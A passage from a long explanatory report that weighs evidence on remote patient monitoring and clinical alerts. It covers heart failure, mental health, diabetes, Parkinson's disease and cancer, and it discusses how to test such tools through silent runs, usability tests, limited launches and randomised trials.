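The intervention group had 133 cardiovascular deaths and heart failure events, compared with 93 in the control group (hazard ratio 1.43). The American College of Cardiology describes the rate as "numerically higher", which usually means the difference could be due to chance. More intervention patients had also had a heart attack before the trial (24% against 16%), so they may have been sicker to begin with.

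The table shows how few patients in the intervention group received prompt treatment. The numbers of patients are calculated from the published percentages.

| Stage | Patients | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Joined the intervention group | 357 | 100% |
| Had at least one high-risk alert | About 207 | 58% |
| Received the diuretic treatment within six months | About 132 | 37% |
| Received it within 14 days of the first alert | About 64 | 18% |

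Only 31% of first alerts led to treatment within 14 days. As a result, fewer than one in five patients in the group the trial compared with usual care received the planned treatment soon after a first alert.

### Too little action, the wrong action or a weak signal

Butler and colleagues think their approach may have been "overly conservative", and their results give this some support. In the intervention group, 80 deaths or heart failure events followed an alert, and in about 66 of them (83%) the patient had received no treatment within 14 days. Clinicians in MANAGE-HF increased treatment in 74% of alert cases, which shows that a more active response is possible.

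A German trial, TIM-HF2, also suggests that a fuller response can help. It randomly assigned 1,571 people with heart failure to usual care with or without a telemedicine programme. Patients in the programme sent their weight, blood pressure, heart rhythm and oxygen level every day, and doctors used an algorithm to help manage their care. NEJM Journal Watch reports a benefit but warns that the patients were highly selected. The programme also included patient education, so the daily data may not account for all of the benefit.

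Too little or slow treatment can explain why the alerts did not help, but it cannot easily explain why the group that received them had more events. Even if nurses had treated all 66 of those patients promptly and prevented half of the events, the intervention group would still have had 100 events, compared with 93 in the control group. Chance and the difference in earlier heart attacks are more likely reasons.

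Comparing patients whom the nurses treated with those they didn't is also risky. Nurses mostly withheld treatment because of recent drug changes or other illnesses, so the untreated patients may have been sicker. The extra diuretics might not have kept some of them out of hospital, and might have harmed others.

The treatment may have been wrong for many alerts. About three-quarters of the patients had a history of atrial fibrillation or a similar fast rhythm, and the score counted atrial fibrillation as a warning sign. Four days of diuretics remove fluid but do not correct the rhythm. In a second analysis of the trial, patients with any rhythm disorder had a 69% higher risk of later heart failure events, and the alert programme did not change how often these disorders occurred.

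The Liverpool alerts had a similar mix of causes. Signs of fluid made up 25% of the abnormal readings, reduced activity 24%, a fast heart rate at night 18% and a fault in how often the pacemaker coordinated the heartbeat 13%. A nurse who could respond only with diuretics could have done little about the pacemaker fault. Find Trial's *Comparing diuretics and afterload reduction for heart failure alerts* lists a trial in Huntsville, Alabama, that addresses the choice of drug. Afterload reduction means relaxing the blood vessels so that the heart pumps against less resistance.

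If the published counts cover the same kinds of event, 53 of the 133 events in the intervention group (40%) had no high-risk alert before them, so even a perfect response to every high-risk alert could not have prevented them.

Many alerts are also not followed by an admission. The Medtronic score used in Liverpool relies on several of the same measurements as the one in ALLEVIATE-HF. In the study that first validated the Medtronic score, 6.8% of high-risk evaluations were followed by a heart failure admission, compared with 0.6% of low-risk ones. If prompt diuretics prevented a third of the admissions after alerts, nurses would have to treat patients after about 44 alerts to prevent one admission.

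Several earlier randomised trials found no benefit from acting on OptiVol alerts, which rely on an even simpler signal, electrical resistance in the chest. The alerts had a positive predictive value of about 20% in one study that Mutirangura and colleagues cite.

The explanations overlap, because a weak signal gives nurses a good reason to hold back. A nurse who has seen most high-risk patients stay well will hesitate to give extra diuretics to someone whose drugs changed last week. Telling her to act faster would mean fewer missed chances to treat, but more people would take a drug they don't need. Slow treatment is the best-documented problem, and a more accurate signal might be the best way to fix it.

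Sensible Medicine's *Good Ideas Need to Pass Muster in the RCT* argues that the reasons for the failure do not matter. That is right for a hospital deciding whether to buy this programme, because the trial tested it as trained staff carried it out, including their hesitations, and a buyer should expect no better. A team designing the next programme can still use the reasons, but only as ideas to test. A faster response with a wider choice of treatments might work, but nobody should sell it as effective until a trial shows that it works.

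### Why the 71-patient pilot cannot show an effect

The evidence for consumer watches is much weaker. Cardiovascular Business' *AI turns wearable device data into actionable insights for heart failure patients* (2026) describes a single-centre pilot in which 71 people with heart failure shared data from their own devices, including Apple, Fitbit and Samsung products. Software combined the readings and showed them to clinicians.

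Afnan Tariq, the cardiologist who presented the results, reported 0.11 hospital admissions per patient per year, for any cause. The article compares this with past rates of 0.87 to 2 among Medicare patients with heart failure and attributes the difference to the technology.

The pilot covered about 108 patient-years, so its rate amounts to about 12 admissions. At the Medicare rates, there would be between 94 and 216 admissions over the same number of patient-years. The software could explain that gap only if it prevented at least 87% of all admissions, including those for falls, infections and cancer. Sacubitril-valsartan, one of the main heart failure drugs, reduced heart failure admissions by 21% in its trial. It is more likely that the two groups differed from the start.

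The pilot's patients were probably healthier than Medicare patients in general. Medicare patients are mostly older people, while watch owners tend to be younger and better off. Someone who pairs a watch with a phone and shares the data for a year and a half is also probably well enough to manage it and keen to look after their health. The Medicare figures include patients who would have been too frail or too ill to take part in the pilot.

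Event rates can be low even without alerts. The control group of ALLEVIATE-HF had 354 patients with recent heart failure problems, and nobody acted on their sensor data. They had 93 cardiovascular deaths and heart failure events over an average of about 17 months, or roughly 0.18 per person per year. This rate leaves out admissions for other causes, so it isn't directly comparable with either rate in the pilot.

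Tariq also described reviewing 440,000 past readings from an 88-year-old patient in four minutes, after which the care team adjusted treatment. The patient had already reported getting worse, so the data may have helped explain the illness rather than given the first warning. A single case can't show what would have happened without the data.

The pilot did show that at least some patients will keep sending data from their own devices. Signals were available a median of 98% of the time, although the researchers set no minimum wear time. To find out whether the data help keep patients out of hospital, the researchers could enrol similar patients and show clinicians the data from a randomly chosen half.

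### Which results from implants apply to watches

The findings about staff should carry over well to wearables, because they depend more on people than on sensors. Nurses will still hesitate when a patient's drugs have just changed, fail to reach some patients and forget how to use a system they open five times a year. They will probably hesitate more with data from a watch, because the data are noisier and a loose strap could always explain an abnormal reading.

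The evidence that short diuretic courses are safe applies in part to alerts from other devices. Three serious events occurred in 931 interventions, and because this rate reflects the drug, it would be much the same whichever device had raised the alert. But nurses had first excluded patients with reasons not to be treated, so a clinic can rely on the figure only if it makes the same checks. A watch that raises more false alerts would also expose more people to treatment for no benefit.

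HeartLogic's accuracy does not carry over to an ordinary watch, because HeartLogic detects heart sounds and fluid in the chest, which the watch doesn't measure. TRUE-HF, the Apple Watch study, tested prediction but not treatment.

The lack of benefit in ALLEVIATE-HF is therefore a serious warning for watch-based scores. A loop recorder measures heart rate, rhythm and activity, as many watches do, but it also measures electrical resistance in the chest, and patients can't take it off because it is implanted. Alerts from that device did not improve outcomes even with a central nursing team and a prescribed treatment, so a company that attaches the same treatment to a watch should have to prove that the combination improves outcomes.

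Implants have also produced good results, but these don't transfer to a watch either. *SEISMIC-HF 1* notes that trials of treatment guided by pressure sensors in the lung artery found fewer hospital admissions. Those trials support treating patients before they have symptoms, but the implants directly measure the pressure that the drugs are meant to lower, whereas a watch measures only indirect signs of trouble, such as a faster pulse or fewer steps. Researchers hope that new sensors worn on the skin will be able to estimate the pressure.

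Even the result for ZOLL's wearable patch may not apply to someone who wears a watch for years. The patients in that study had just left hospital, and about one in five of the control group were readmitted within 90 days. If only 2% of a stable group would be admitted in the same period, the same 38% reduction would prevent one admission for about every 130 people monitored, compared with one for every 14 in the study. A clinic with few nurses would benefit more from lending wearables to patients for the first three months after an admission than from monitoring everyone who owns one.

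## Evidence from mental health, diabetes and other fields

ALLEVIATE-HF found no benefit from acting on alerts. The problem could be alerts in general or heart failure in particular, where several illnesses can produce the same readings. Evidence from other fields helps to separate these explanations. For each field, we consider whether clinicians responded, whether treatment changed and whether patients did better.

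### How phone data might reveal a relapse

People relapsing into severe mental illness often change their routines before anyone recognises that they are ill. They may sleep less, stop going to work or hardly use their phones. Passive sensing may detect these changes.

Salom, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Phenotyping of Behavioral Instability*, tested this in 92 adults from two mental health centres in Madrid. The patients had bipolar disorder (periods of depression and of abnormally high mood), a personality disorder, an addiction, or an addiction together with another mental illness. An app ran in the background of their own phones for an average of four months. During that time, the centres' records showed 40 relapses in 21 patients. The software worked in three steps:

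1. It summarised each day by phone use, steps, distance travelled, activity, sleep and presence at work.
2. It described the day as a mixture of eight typical patterns of behaviour.
3. It estimated the probability that the patient's recent routine had ended and a new one had begun. If the probability was high enough, it raised an alarm.

An alarm counted as correct if a relapse followed within seven days. The method detects changes in routine, so a holiday or a new job could also trigger an alarm.

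The software had an AUROC of 0.83 and caught 40% of relapses when the threshold was set to give a 5% false positive rate. But only 2.6% of its alarms were true, or roughly 16 out of about 601. The average warning was 3.4 days. A clinic with 1,000 such patients would get 53 alarms a day. At 15 minutes per alarm, staff would spend 13 hours to find one or two patients who were about to relapse. Salom and colleagues say the system is not ready for clinical use.

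Even these results are probably too favourable, because the researchers chose the software's settings using the same 40 relapses on which they measured its accuracy. Some of the model's apparent accuracy may also come from distinguishing weekdays from weekends. When the researchers tested each type of data alone, whether a day fell on a weekend gave an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.67 for sleep. The day of the week is not information about a patient's health, so there must be another explanation. For example, staff may record relapses more often on working days. The final model left out the weekend indicator but kept presence at work, which carried largely the same information.

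The study was observational and did not test alerts to clinicians, so it cannot answer any of the three questions.

### Small studies and rare relapses

Studies of psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality, have similar problems. *Using AI to Detect Psychosis Relapse* (Ghelfi, Healy and colleagues, 2026) found only ten studies of AI for detecting relapses. These had 7 to 268 participants each, and several analysed the same patients. The table gives the review's main results.

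| Data | Patients | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Phone sensors, calls and texts | 60 | Sensitivity 25%, specificity 88% |
| The same app, with a different model | 63 | Sensitivity 77%, but only 6% of alarms true |
| Facebook posts | 51 | Sensitivity 38%, specificity 71% |
| Internet searches | 42, plus 74 people without psychosis | AUROC about 0.7 |
| Smartwatch, in one study with video | 10 | AUROC 0.63 to 0.78 |
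| Variation in heartbeat from a smartwatch | 7 | Sensitivity 99%, falling to 85% in 30 other patients |

The study in the second row has the same weakness as the Madrid study. Its model found most relapses, but about 16 of every 17 alarms were false. The Facebook model had a much higher positive predictive value, 66%, but its developers studied only people who had relapsed, so relapse was far more common in their data than it would be in a clinic. The last row shows how much accuracy can fall when a model is used on new patients.

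Two other reviews reach similar conclusions. *Digital phenotyping and digital monitoring technologies for relapse detection in mental health* (Dormechele, Addo and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 studies and found mixed results for wearables and prediction algorithms. Text-message programmes and therapy apps did better, but they deliver support as well as monitoring. *Biomarkers for Predicting Clinical Deterioration in Schizophrenia-Spectrum Disorders* (Ricci, Sarni and colleagues, 2026) compared phone data with blood tests, brain scans and electrical recordings of the brain, and found no single measure accurate enough to guide routine treatment.

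### Rhythms: phone data that prompt a question

False alarms do less harm if they lead to a questionnaire instead of a call from a nurse. In *The Trifecta of Industry, Academic, and Health System Partnership to Improve Mental Health Care*, Epperson, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested Rhythms, a system that works mostly this way. They built it into the patient app and health record of a large Colorado health system and enrolled 104 outpatients with depression, bipolar disorder or another mood disorder for six weeks each.

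Every day, Rhythms turned data on location, movement and phone use into 65 measures of behaviour. Fifteen fixed rules decided when to send the patient questions about depression, anxiety, mania and suicidal thoughts. One rule applied to people with major depression who had spent long periods at home for more than a week. A separate model estimated the risk of a high depression score, but a high estimate produced only a medium-level flag on a dashboard unless the patient's answers supported it.

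| | Urgent alert | Emergency alert |
|---|---|---|
| Typical trigger | Severe anxiety, or suicidal thoughts without intent to act | Suicidal intent, past suicidal behaviour or signs of severe mania |
| Expected response | Up to three calls within 24 hours | A call within 15 minutes |
| If staff could not reach the patient | No further step specified | Emergency services check on the patient at home |
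| Alerts in 16 weeks | 19 | 2 |

A care coordinator handled urgent alerts during working hours, and a virtual mental health centre covered nights, weekends and holidays. Eight of the 19 urgent alerts came outside working hours, so a service limited to those hours would have left many of them waiting. For emergencies, a pager beeped every five minutes until someone acknowledged the alert. Staff made every call on time, and neither of the two emergencies led to a hospital referral or a home check.

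The answer to the first question is therefore yes, but the alerts provide little evidence about the phone sensors. All the triggers that Epperson and colleagues report were questionnaire answers. Fifteen urgent alerts involved suicidal thoughts, 12 severe anxiety and three possible mania, with some overlap. Phone data showing a sharp drop in sleep in someone with bipolar disorder could also trigger an alert, but none of the reported alerts arose this way. One emergency alert came from a question about whether the patient had ever acted to end their life, so it may have concerned an event years earlier.

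The workload was modest. An average of 64 people were monitored at any time, and the alert rate was equivalent to about 20 a week per 1,000 patients, compared with about 370 for the Madrid software. However, most of the Colorado patients were fairly stable, with an average depression score of 6.5 out of 27.

The study did not count changes in treatment, and it had no comparison group. Epperson and colleagues suggest that the lack of adverse outcomes shows the alert limits were about right, but few crises were likely among 104 mostly stable patients in so short a time. They don't report how many patients got worse without an alert. The founders of the company that makes Rhythms were among the researchers. The system required an iPhone, and 60 of the 86 people who were screened but did not enrol had Android phones.

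### Four Danish trials in bipolar disorder

Randomised trials can answer the third question. A research group in Copenhagen has run four trials in bipolar disorder, with 506 patients in total. In each trial, some patients rated their mood and other symptoms daily on a phone, and clinicians received the data and could respond.

In the second trial, MONARCA II, a nurse with experience of bipolar disorder reviewed the data two or three times a week and used predefined scores to decide when to respond, according to the protocol, *Daily electronic monitoring of subjective and objective measures of illness activity*. Every patient provided self-ratings, and some phones also sent behavioural data automatically.

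| Trial | Patients | Length | Comparison group | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONARCA I | 78 | 6 months | Phone for ordinary use | No significant effect on depression or mania |
| MONARCA II | 129 | 9 months | Standard treatment | No significant effect on depression or mania |
| RADMIS | 98, recently discharged from hospital | 6 months | Standard treatment | No significant effect on readmissions (hazard ratio 1.05) |
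| SmartBipolar | 201 | 6 months | The same app without clinical feedback, or mood ratings only | No difference in how much mood varied |

*Daily electronic self-monitoring in bipolar disorder using smartphones* (2015) reports the results of MONARCA I. *The effect of smartphone-based monitoring on illness activity in bipolar disorder* (Faurholt-Jepsen, Frost and colleagues, 2019) reports the results of MONARCA II, and *Reducing the rate of psychiatric Re-ADMISsions in Bipolar Disorder using smartphones* (Faurholt-Jepsen, Tønning and colleagues, 2021) reports those of RADMIS. *The effect of smartphone-based monitoring and treatment including clinical feedback* (Faurholt-Jepsen, Risom and colleagues, 2026) reports the SmartBipolar trial.

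RADMIS was too small to rule out an important effect. Its 95% confidence interval for readmissions ran from 0.54 to 1.91, so feedback might have nearly halved the rate or nearly doubled it. In SmartBipolar, the estimated effect on mood instability was zero. This result is harder to dismiss because SmartBipolar was the largest of the four trials and one of its comparison groups used the same app and exercises, so the only planned difference was clinicians' feedback.

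The smaller effects were inconsistent. Monitored patients had fewer manic episodes but more depressive ones in MONARCA II, and slightly worse manic symptoms in RADMIS. In both trials they reported less stress than patients receiving standard treatment. SmartBipolar found no such benefit, perhaps because its comparison groups also tracked their mood on a phone. If so, the benefit comes from the tracking itself, and a clinic could provide it without paying a nurse to read the data.

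*Effectiveness of smartphone-based ambulatory assessment (SBAA-BD)* (2018), the protocol for a German trial in bipolar disorder, addresses this problem. Both groups have the same phone monitoring for 18 months, but psychiatrists see warnings for only one of them.

The main results of the Danish trials cover symptoms and readmissions, not how often psychiatrists changed a treatment, so they can't show whether clinicians did too little or did the wrong thing. Clinicians also have few quick options for treating bipolar disorder. Many of the drugs take weeks to work fully, and an antidepressant can trigger mania in some patients, so a psychiatrist may reasonably wait when someone reports three bad days.

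### Schizophrenia: alerts without a change of drug

In schizophrenia, a psychiatrist can respond immediately to early signs of relapse by raising the dose of an antipsychotic drug. A Czech programme called ITAREPS used text messages to ask about these signs and told the psychiatrist when to raise the dose.

Španiel, Vohlídka and colleagues (2008) reported the first results in *The Information Technology Aided Relapse Prevention Programme in Schizophrenia*. The 73 patients had 77% fewer hospital admissions after joining the programme than before, but the study had no comparison group.

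Two randomised trials followed. In *Effectiveness of the information technology-aided program of relapse prevention in schizophrenia (ITAREPS)* (2012), 75 patients used the programme and 71 did not, and after a year the groups did not differ in how many patients had stayed out of hospital. Psychiatrists had not increased the dose after 61% of alerts. The second trial, *Psychiatrist's adherence* (2015), included 146 patients, lasted 18 months and also found no benefit (hazard ratio for admission 1.21, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 2.61).

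Both research teams blamed the lack of action on alerts. In the first trial, the risk of admission was about 11 times as high when an alert did not lead to a dose increase. In the second, each such alert was associated with a 38% higher risk. But these comparisons are not randomised. Some patients may have refused a higher dose because they were already losing trust in treatment, which is a danger sign. Others may have gone into hospital before the psychiatrist could act. The 11-fold figure is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 80.

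A Japanese trial had a much better result. MedPath's *Effectiveness of Information Technology Aided Relapse Prevention Program in Schizophrenia (ITAREPS)* reports a hazard ratio of 0.21 for readmission, and an average of 18.5 days in hospital with the programme compared with 88.8 without it. The programme may work when clinicians follow it, but one favourable trial does not outweigh two neutral ones. The 2015 trial paper suggests combining the alerts with visiting nurses, who could see the patient quickly.

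In a British trial, by contrast, staff used the system but the alerts were poor. In *Smartphone-Enhanced Symptom Management In Psychosis*, Lewis, Ainsworth and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 81 people in Manchester and London to usual care with or without an app called ClinTouch. The app asked about symptoms at least twice a day for 12 weeks. Each patient's care coordinator, usually a nurse, weighted the symptoms that had preceded that patient's earlier relapses. The coordinator received an alert if the total rose 40% above baseline, or 25% twice in a row.

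Every coordinator used the system, looking at the data 24 times per patient on average. But when Lewis and colleagues compared the alerts with warning signs in the patients' notes, specificity was only 8%, and 29% of alerts were true. One likely reason is that the baseline came from the first three days of ratings, too few to capture a patient's usual ups and downs. The notes may also have missed some real warning signs.

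Overall, ClinTouch did not significantly reduce psychotic symptoms. London patients, who were in the first years of illness, improved more with the app than without it, but Manchester patients, most of whom had been ill for much longer, did not. The alerts are unlikely to have caused the London improvement because they flagged nearly everyone. A link to the health record doesn't explain it either, since Manchester had the link and London had to rely on emails. Tracking their own symptoms may have helped the London patients, or the result may be due to chance.

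The ILIA trial, in which both patient and clinician receive the alert, may show whether shared responsibility leads to more action.

### TIDE: a weekly list for diabetes educators

In type 1 diabetes, the body makes little or no insulin, so patients have to take it. Many wear a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor that measures glucose every five minutes, or 288 times a day. Clinicians summarise the readings as time in range, the percentage that fall between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre.

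At Stanford's children's diabetes clinic, a diabetes educator used to open each patient's data every week to decide who needed help. The clinic's software, TIDE, now analyses everyone's data and ranks the patients for her. Kurtzig, Addala and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantitative Framework*, list the reasons for putting a patient forward:

- less than 65% of time in range
- more than 4% of time below 70, or more than 1% below about 55
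- a fall of more than 15 percentage points in time in range since the previous week
- more than half of the readings missing

Educators review patients weekly in the first year after diagnosis and monthly after that. They look at the glucose pattern, decide what to change and send the family a message through the health record. TIDE does not recommend a dose.

*Algorithm-Enabled, Personalized Glucose Management for Type 1 Diabetes at the Population Scale* (Scheinker, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reports a seven-week test of an earlier version of TIDE, during which the number of patients grew from 56 to 64. An educator reviewed every patient and judged who needed a message. TIDE had flagged 99% of the patients she judged to need one, and using it would have spared her from reviewing 43% of the whole group.

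About half of the patients whom TIDE flagged did not need a message. That is a lower share of false flags than with most heart failure alerts, and each false flag also takes less time to handle. In an average review, opening and checking the data took 1.5 minutes, and writing notes and the message took another three.

The clinic reached this version by trial and error. After four weeks of use, the team removed average glucose from the display and lowered the time-in-range target from 70% to 60%, because too many flags had led to no change in dose.

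A clinic with sicker patients would need different rules. Scheinker and colleagues ran TIDE on past data from 1,365 people in eight groups. In the group with the highest glucose, a fixed limit on time in range would have flagged 95% of patients at each weekly review, too many for staff to decide whom to help first. Flagging patients whose time in range had fallen from their own previous level would have picked out 22%. The clinic would still need the fixed limit for patients whose control is always poor.

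Educators estimated that TIDE cut the time they spend on each patient from 3.2 minutes a week to 1.3. For 1,000 patients, that would reduce the total from 53 hours a week to 22. The clinic has no automatic record of the time educators spend.

*Insulin dose adjustment policy for certified diabetes care and education specialists* (2025) describes a hospital policy under which educators can also act on what they find, adjusting insulin by up to 10% to 20%, or by one unit.

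Among 133 young people in the clinic's 4T Study, the average HbA1c was 6.58% a year after diagnosis. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects glucose over the past two to three months, and the usual American target for children is below 7%. The team also made the programme easy to join by lending devices to families without a suitable phone and paying for sensors when insurance did not. Of the 159 young people it assessed, 84% enrolled.

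Yet it is unknown how much of this result is due to TIDE, because the study did not randomly assign patients and the programme combined early glucose sensors, tighter targets and regular contact with an educator. Many children also still produce some insulin in the first year, which makes their glucose easier to control. The evidence that TIDE saves staff time is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves health.

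### Parkinson's disease: treating to a target

The main drug for Parkinson's disease, levodopa, is also easy to adjust. Too little leaves the patient slow and stiff, and too much can cause involuntary movements. Patients often find it hard to describe how these problems change over a day, so the doctor may learn something new from a wrist sensor.

*A blinded, controlled trial of objective measurement in Parkinson's disease* (Woodrow, Horne and colleagues, 2020) tested one such sensor, the Personal KinetiGraph. Doctors adjusted treatment for 75 patients over several visits until the sensor's scores were within a target range. For another 79 patients, they did not use the sensor's results and adjusted treatment until they judged it to be as good as possible. Scores on a standard scale of symptoms and disability improved significantly in the first group but not in the second.

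This result is promising, but a significant change in only one group is weaker evidence than a significant difference between the two groups. Horne also helped to develop the sensor. The target probably mattered as much as the measurement, since it gave doctors a reason to keep adjusting treatment in patients who seemed well enough. A clinic that judged a sensor by counting changed treatment plans would not learn whether the changes helped.

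### Cancer: symptoms that nurses can treat

Cancer teams have had good results with simple questionnaires. Basch, Deal and colleagues (2017) studied 766 people having chemotherapy for advanced cancer at a New York hospital. Some were randomly assigned to report 12 common symptoms, such as pain and nausea, on a computer or tablet. When a symptom was severe or getting worse, the system emailed a nurse.

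Nurses took a specific action after 77% of alerts, such as giving advice, arranging a drug for the symptom or having the chemotherapy dose changed. Patients who reported their symptoms had a better quality of life, fewer emergency visits and a longer median survival (31.2 months compared with 26.0).

A larger trial, PRO-TECT, tested weekly symptom reports in 1,191 people with advanced cancer at 52 community clinics in the United States. Patients again had better physical function and symptom control, but they did not live longer. The survival benefit in New York may have been a chance finding, or it may have been specific to that hospital. The evidence for improvement in daily life is stronger because both trials found it.

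Neither trial used passive sensing. The evidence for using activity data is weaker so far. Bartel and colleagues showed cancer clinicians graphs of steps and heart rate, and the clinicians did not, on average, change their recommendations.

### What goes with success

One theory is that monitoring works when clinicians accept the measure, can adjust treatment at once and have a team to do the monitoring. The table rates six programmes on these three conditions, but the ratings are judgements and six programmes are too few for a firm test of the theory.

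| Programme | Accepted measure | Treatment adjustable at once | Dedicated team | Did patients do better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIDE in diabetes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably, but no randomised comparison |
| Symptom reports in cancer | Yes | Usually | No, the clinic's own nurses | Yes, in daily life |
| Wrist sensor in Parkinson's disease | Partly | Yes | No, the patient's doctor | Probably, in one trial |
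| Phone feedback in bipolar disorder | Partly | Seldom | Yes, at least in MONARCA II | No |
| ITAREPS in schizophrenia | Partly | Yes | No | No in two trials, yes in one |
| ALLEVIATE-HF in heart failure | No | Yes | Yes | No |

In the successful cancer trials, the nurses already looked after the patients and had the authority to act, or quick access to someone who did. ALLEVIATE-HF had a dedicated team of central nurses and found no benefit, so having a dedicated team does not explain why some trials succeeded and others failed.

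An adjustable treatment seems necessary for a programme to succeed, but not sufficient. All three of the more successful programmes had one. ITAREPS and ALLEVIATE-HF did too, but psychiatrists in ITAREPS and nurses in ALLEVIATE-HF often did not use it.

The programmes differ most clearly in what they measure. A glucose reading, a report of nausea and a record of slow movement each describe the problem the clinician is about to treat, and help show whether the treatment has worked. A relapse score or a heart failure index predicts a future event from indirect signs, so the clinician has to trust the prediction and then work out its cause. AIM-POWER belongs with the first group, since its advice on heart failure drugs relied on blood pressure and heart rate.

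Another possible explanation for this pattern is that diabetes and nausea are easier to treat than schizophrenia or advanced heart failure, regardless of the measure used. Only a trial comparing two kinds of alert in the same disease could show which explanation is correct.

Until then, a cautious design would use an indirect score to decide whom to check and a direct measure to decide on treatment. Rhythms already does the first part when a change in routine prompts a questionnaire. For the woman with heart failure, a rising score could prompt questions about breathlessness and swelling and a blood test for natriuretic peptides. The clinic would have to keep the MANAGE-HF rule that a lack of symptoms is no reason to stop, and it would need the test results within a day or two, in time for treatment.

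## Testing a tool before and after it goes live

Using a watch score to decide whom to check and a blood test to decide whom to treat is a sensible design, but a clinic still needs to test it on its own patients and staff. A silent run, a usability test, a limited launch and a controlled trial, in that order, find most problems while they are still easy to fix. The clinic then keeps checking the tool for as long as it is in use, because scores that work at launch often get worse.

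### The silent run

In a silent run, the software scores real patients as their data arrive, but the clinicians treating them don't see the results. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports a silent run of a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. The model's AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent run, which is no better than guessing.

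The model did worse on the new patients mainly because of the file format of their images. It had learned from JPEG images, and the new ones included PNG files. Saving them as JPEGs raised the AUROC to 0.85. The new patients were also younger, and more of them had the problem in the right kidney, but adding age and side to the model barely helped. A risk score based on watch data could also fail if an app update changed the time stamps on night-time readings.

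The threshold also needs a local check. After the repair, specificity at the planned threshold was 32%, compared with 69% in development. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a hospital risk score whose ranking and calibration both held up in a new group of patients. However, almost none of the new scores reached the old threshold, so the system would have sent hardly any alerts in live use.

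How long the run should last depends on what the clinic wants to learn. The imaginary clinic with 1,000 patients, 200 deteriorations a year and 24 alerts a day would see about 340 alerts in two weeks, enough to estimate the workload. Estimating sensitivity would take longer, because three months would bring only about 50 deteriorations. If the score flagged 40 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. A year of data at the same detection rate would narrow that range to 74% to 85%.

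Testing a score in subgroups takes even longer. Kwong and colleagues report a sensitivity of 100% for girls in their second silent run, but only six of the kidneys that needed surgery belonged to girls, so the true sensitivity could be as low as 54%. A clinic with few patients in a group should report the numbers and keep collecting data rather than conclude that the score works equally well for everyone.

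Some alerts have no clear outcome to compare them with. In *Results of the “GER-e-TEC” Experiment*, a study of older patients, two professionals not involved in the patients' care read the records afterwards and judged whether each alert had been relevant. The clinic should also store every raw reading so it can replay the data with other settings. *Alert burden when monitoring patients’ vital signs continuously at home* reports that filters cut alerts from a median of 74 per patient per day to five, but the study could not show whether the filters also removed warnings of real deterioration.

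Most published silent runs focus on accuracy. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent runs, few of which examined how people would use the tool. Silent runs have no formal guidelines yet, but a project called CANAIRI is developing some, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

### A usability test against the clock

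A usability test shows whether nurses can use the screen correctly in the time they have. Published studies offer little guidance. *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems*, a 2026 review, found that only 29% of studies described the clinicians who used the devices.

The imaginary clinic could ask ten nurses to handle 12 old cases each, with 90 seconds per case and a phone that rings occasionally. Some cases should contain traps, such as a loose strap, a patient with too few nights of data, or a diuretic dose that changed yesterday. The clinic records the time, the action chosen and whether the nurse noticed the trap. Ten nurses are enough to find common faults. A fault that affects one nurse in four has a 94% chance of affecting at least one of the ten (1 − 0.75¹⁰).

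The test should take place where the nurses work. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) describes an eye-screening system that was as accurate as specialists on stored images but failed in clinics in Thailand. Poor lighting and slow internet connections caused it to reject images and disrupted the nurses' work.

### A limited launch with stopping rules

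In a limited launch, staff act on alerts for a small number of patients. The first phase of ALLEVIATE-HF is a useful model. *Personalized Intervention Strategy Based on a Risk Score* (Kahwash, Zile and colleagues, 2024) describes 59 patients with the implanted monitor. For 41 of them, the system collected scores for seven months before any alert could lead to treatment.

Under the protocol, nurses stopped the extra diuretics if the patient's weight or blood pressure fell below a limit that the patient's doctor had set. They paused the programme for seven days if the patient had a passing illness such as a fever, and for 14 days after a change in heart failure drugs. No patient could have more than three courses in 90 days.

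Patients received 118 courses of treatment with no treatment-related serious adverse events. When an event has not occurred in n courses, its true rate is probably below about 3/n, which here is 2.5%. To be fairly sure that serious harm follows fewer than 5% of courses, a clinic therefore needs 60 courses in a row without serious harm.

The first phase also gave an early sign of the problem that affected the main trial. Safety rules led nurses to withhold treatment after 71 of 146 alerts. Seventeen heart failure events followed a high-risk score within 30 days, and the patient had received the treatment in the previous 60 days in only four of those cases. The main trial was already running when these results appeared. A clinic that sees this pattern in a limited launch should correct it before adding patients.

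The service as a whole needs stopping rules too. The imaginary clinic might pause alerts if:

- a patient suffers serious harm that the treatment may have caused
- more than 10% of alerts pass their deadline two weeks in a row
- the number of alerts reaches twice the level in the silent run
- more than 30% of patients have no valid score

A named doctor at the clinic, rather than the seller, should have the authority to pause alerts. If the problem affects only one group, such as patients over 70, Fosset and colleagues suggest pausing alerts for that group alone. Either way, staff must tell affected patients that nobody is watching their data.

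### What to randomise

A controlled trial is needed to show whether patients would have done as well without the alerts, because a limited launch cannot show this. The trial's designers have to decide what to randomize, and Pletcher, Flaherman and colleagues (2020) discuss the options in *Randomized Controlled Trials of Electronic Health Record Interventions*.

The main danger is contamination, in which the control group receives part of what the trial is testing. A nurse who learns from alerts that rapid weight gain is a warning sign may start calling control patients about it too. The two groups then become more alike, so a useful tool can appear to have no effect.

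| What the trial randomises | Risk of contamination | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Moderate, if the same staff treat both groups | Admissions and other health outcomes, with a separate team handling alerts |
| Clinicians | Moderate, because colleagues share patients and cover for each other | Changes in prescribing |
| Whole clinics | Low | New staffing or a new way of working |
| Single alerts | High, because one patient may have some alerts shown and others hidden | Comparing two displays by what the nurse does next |

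Randomising clinics rather than individual patients reduces contamination but requires more patients, because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes and so each adds less information. The required number is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of patients per clinic and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clinics. With 50 patients per clinic and an ICC of 0.02, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98, so the trial needs about twice as many patients.

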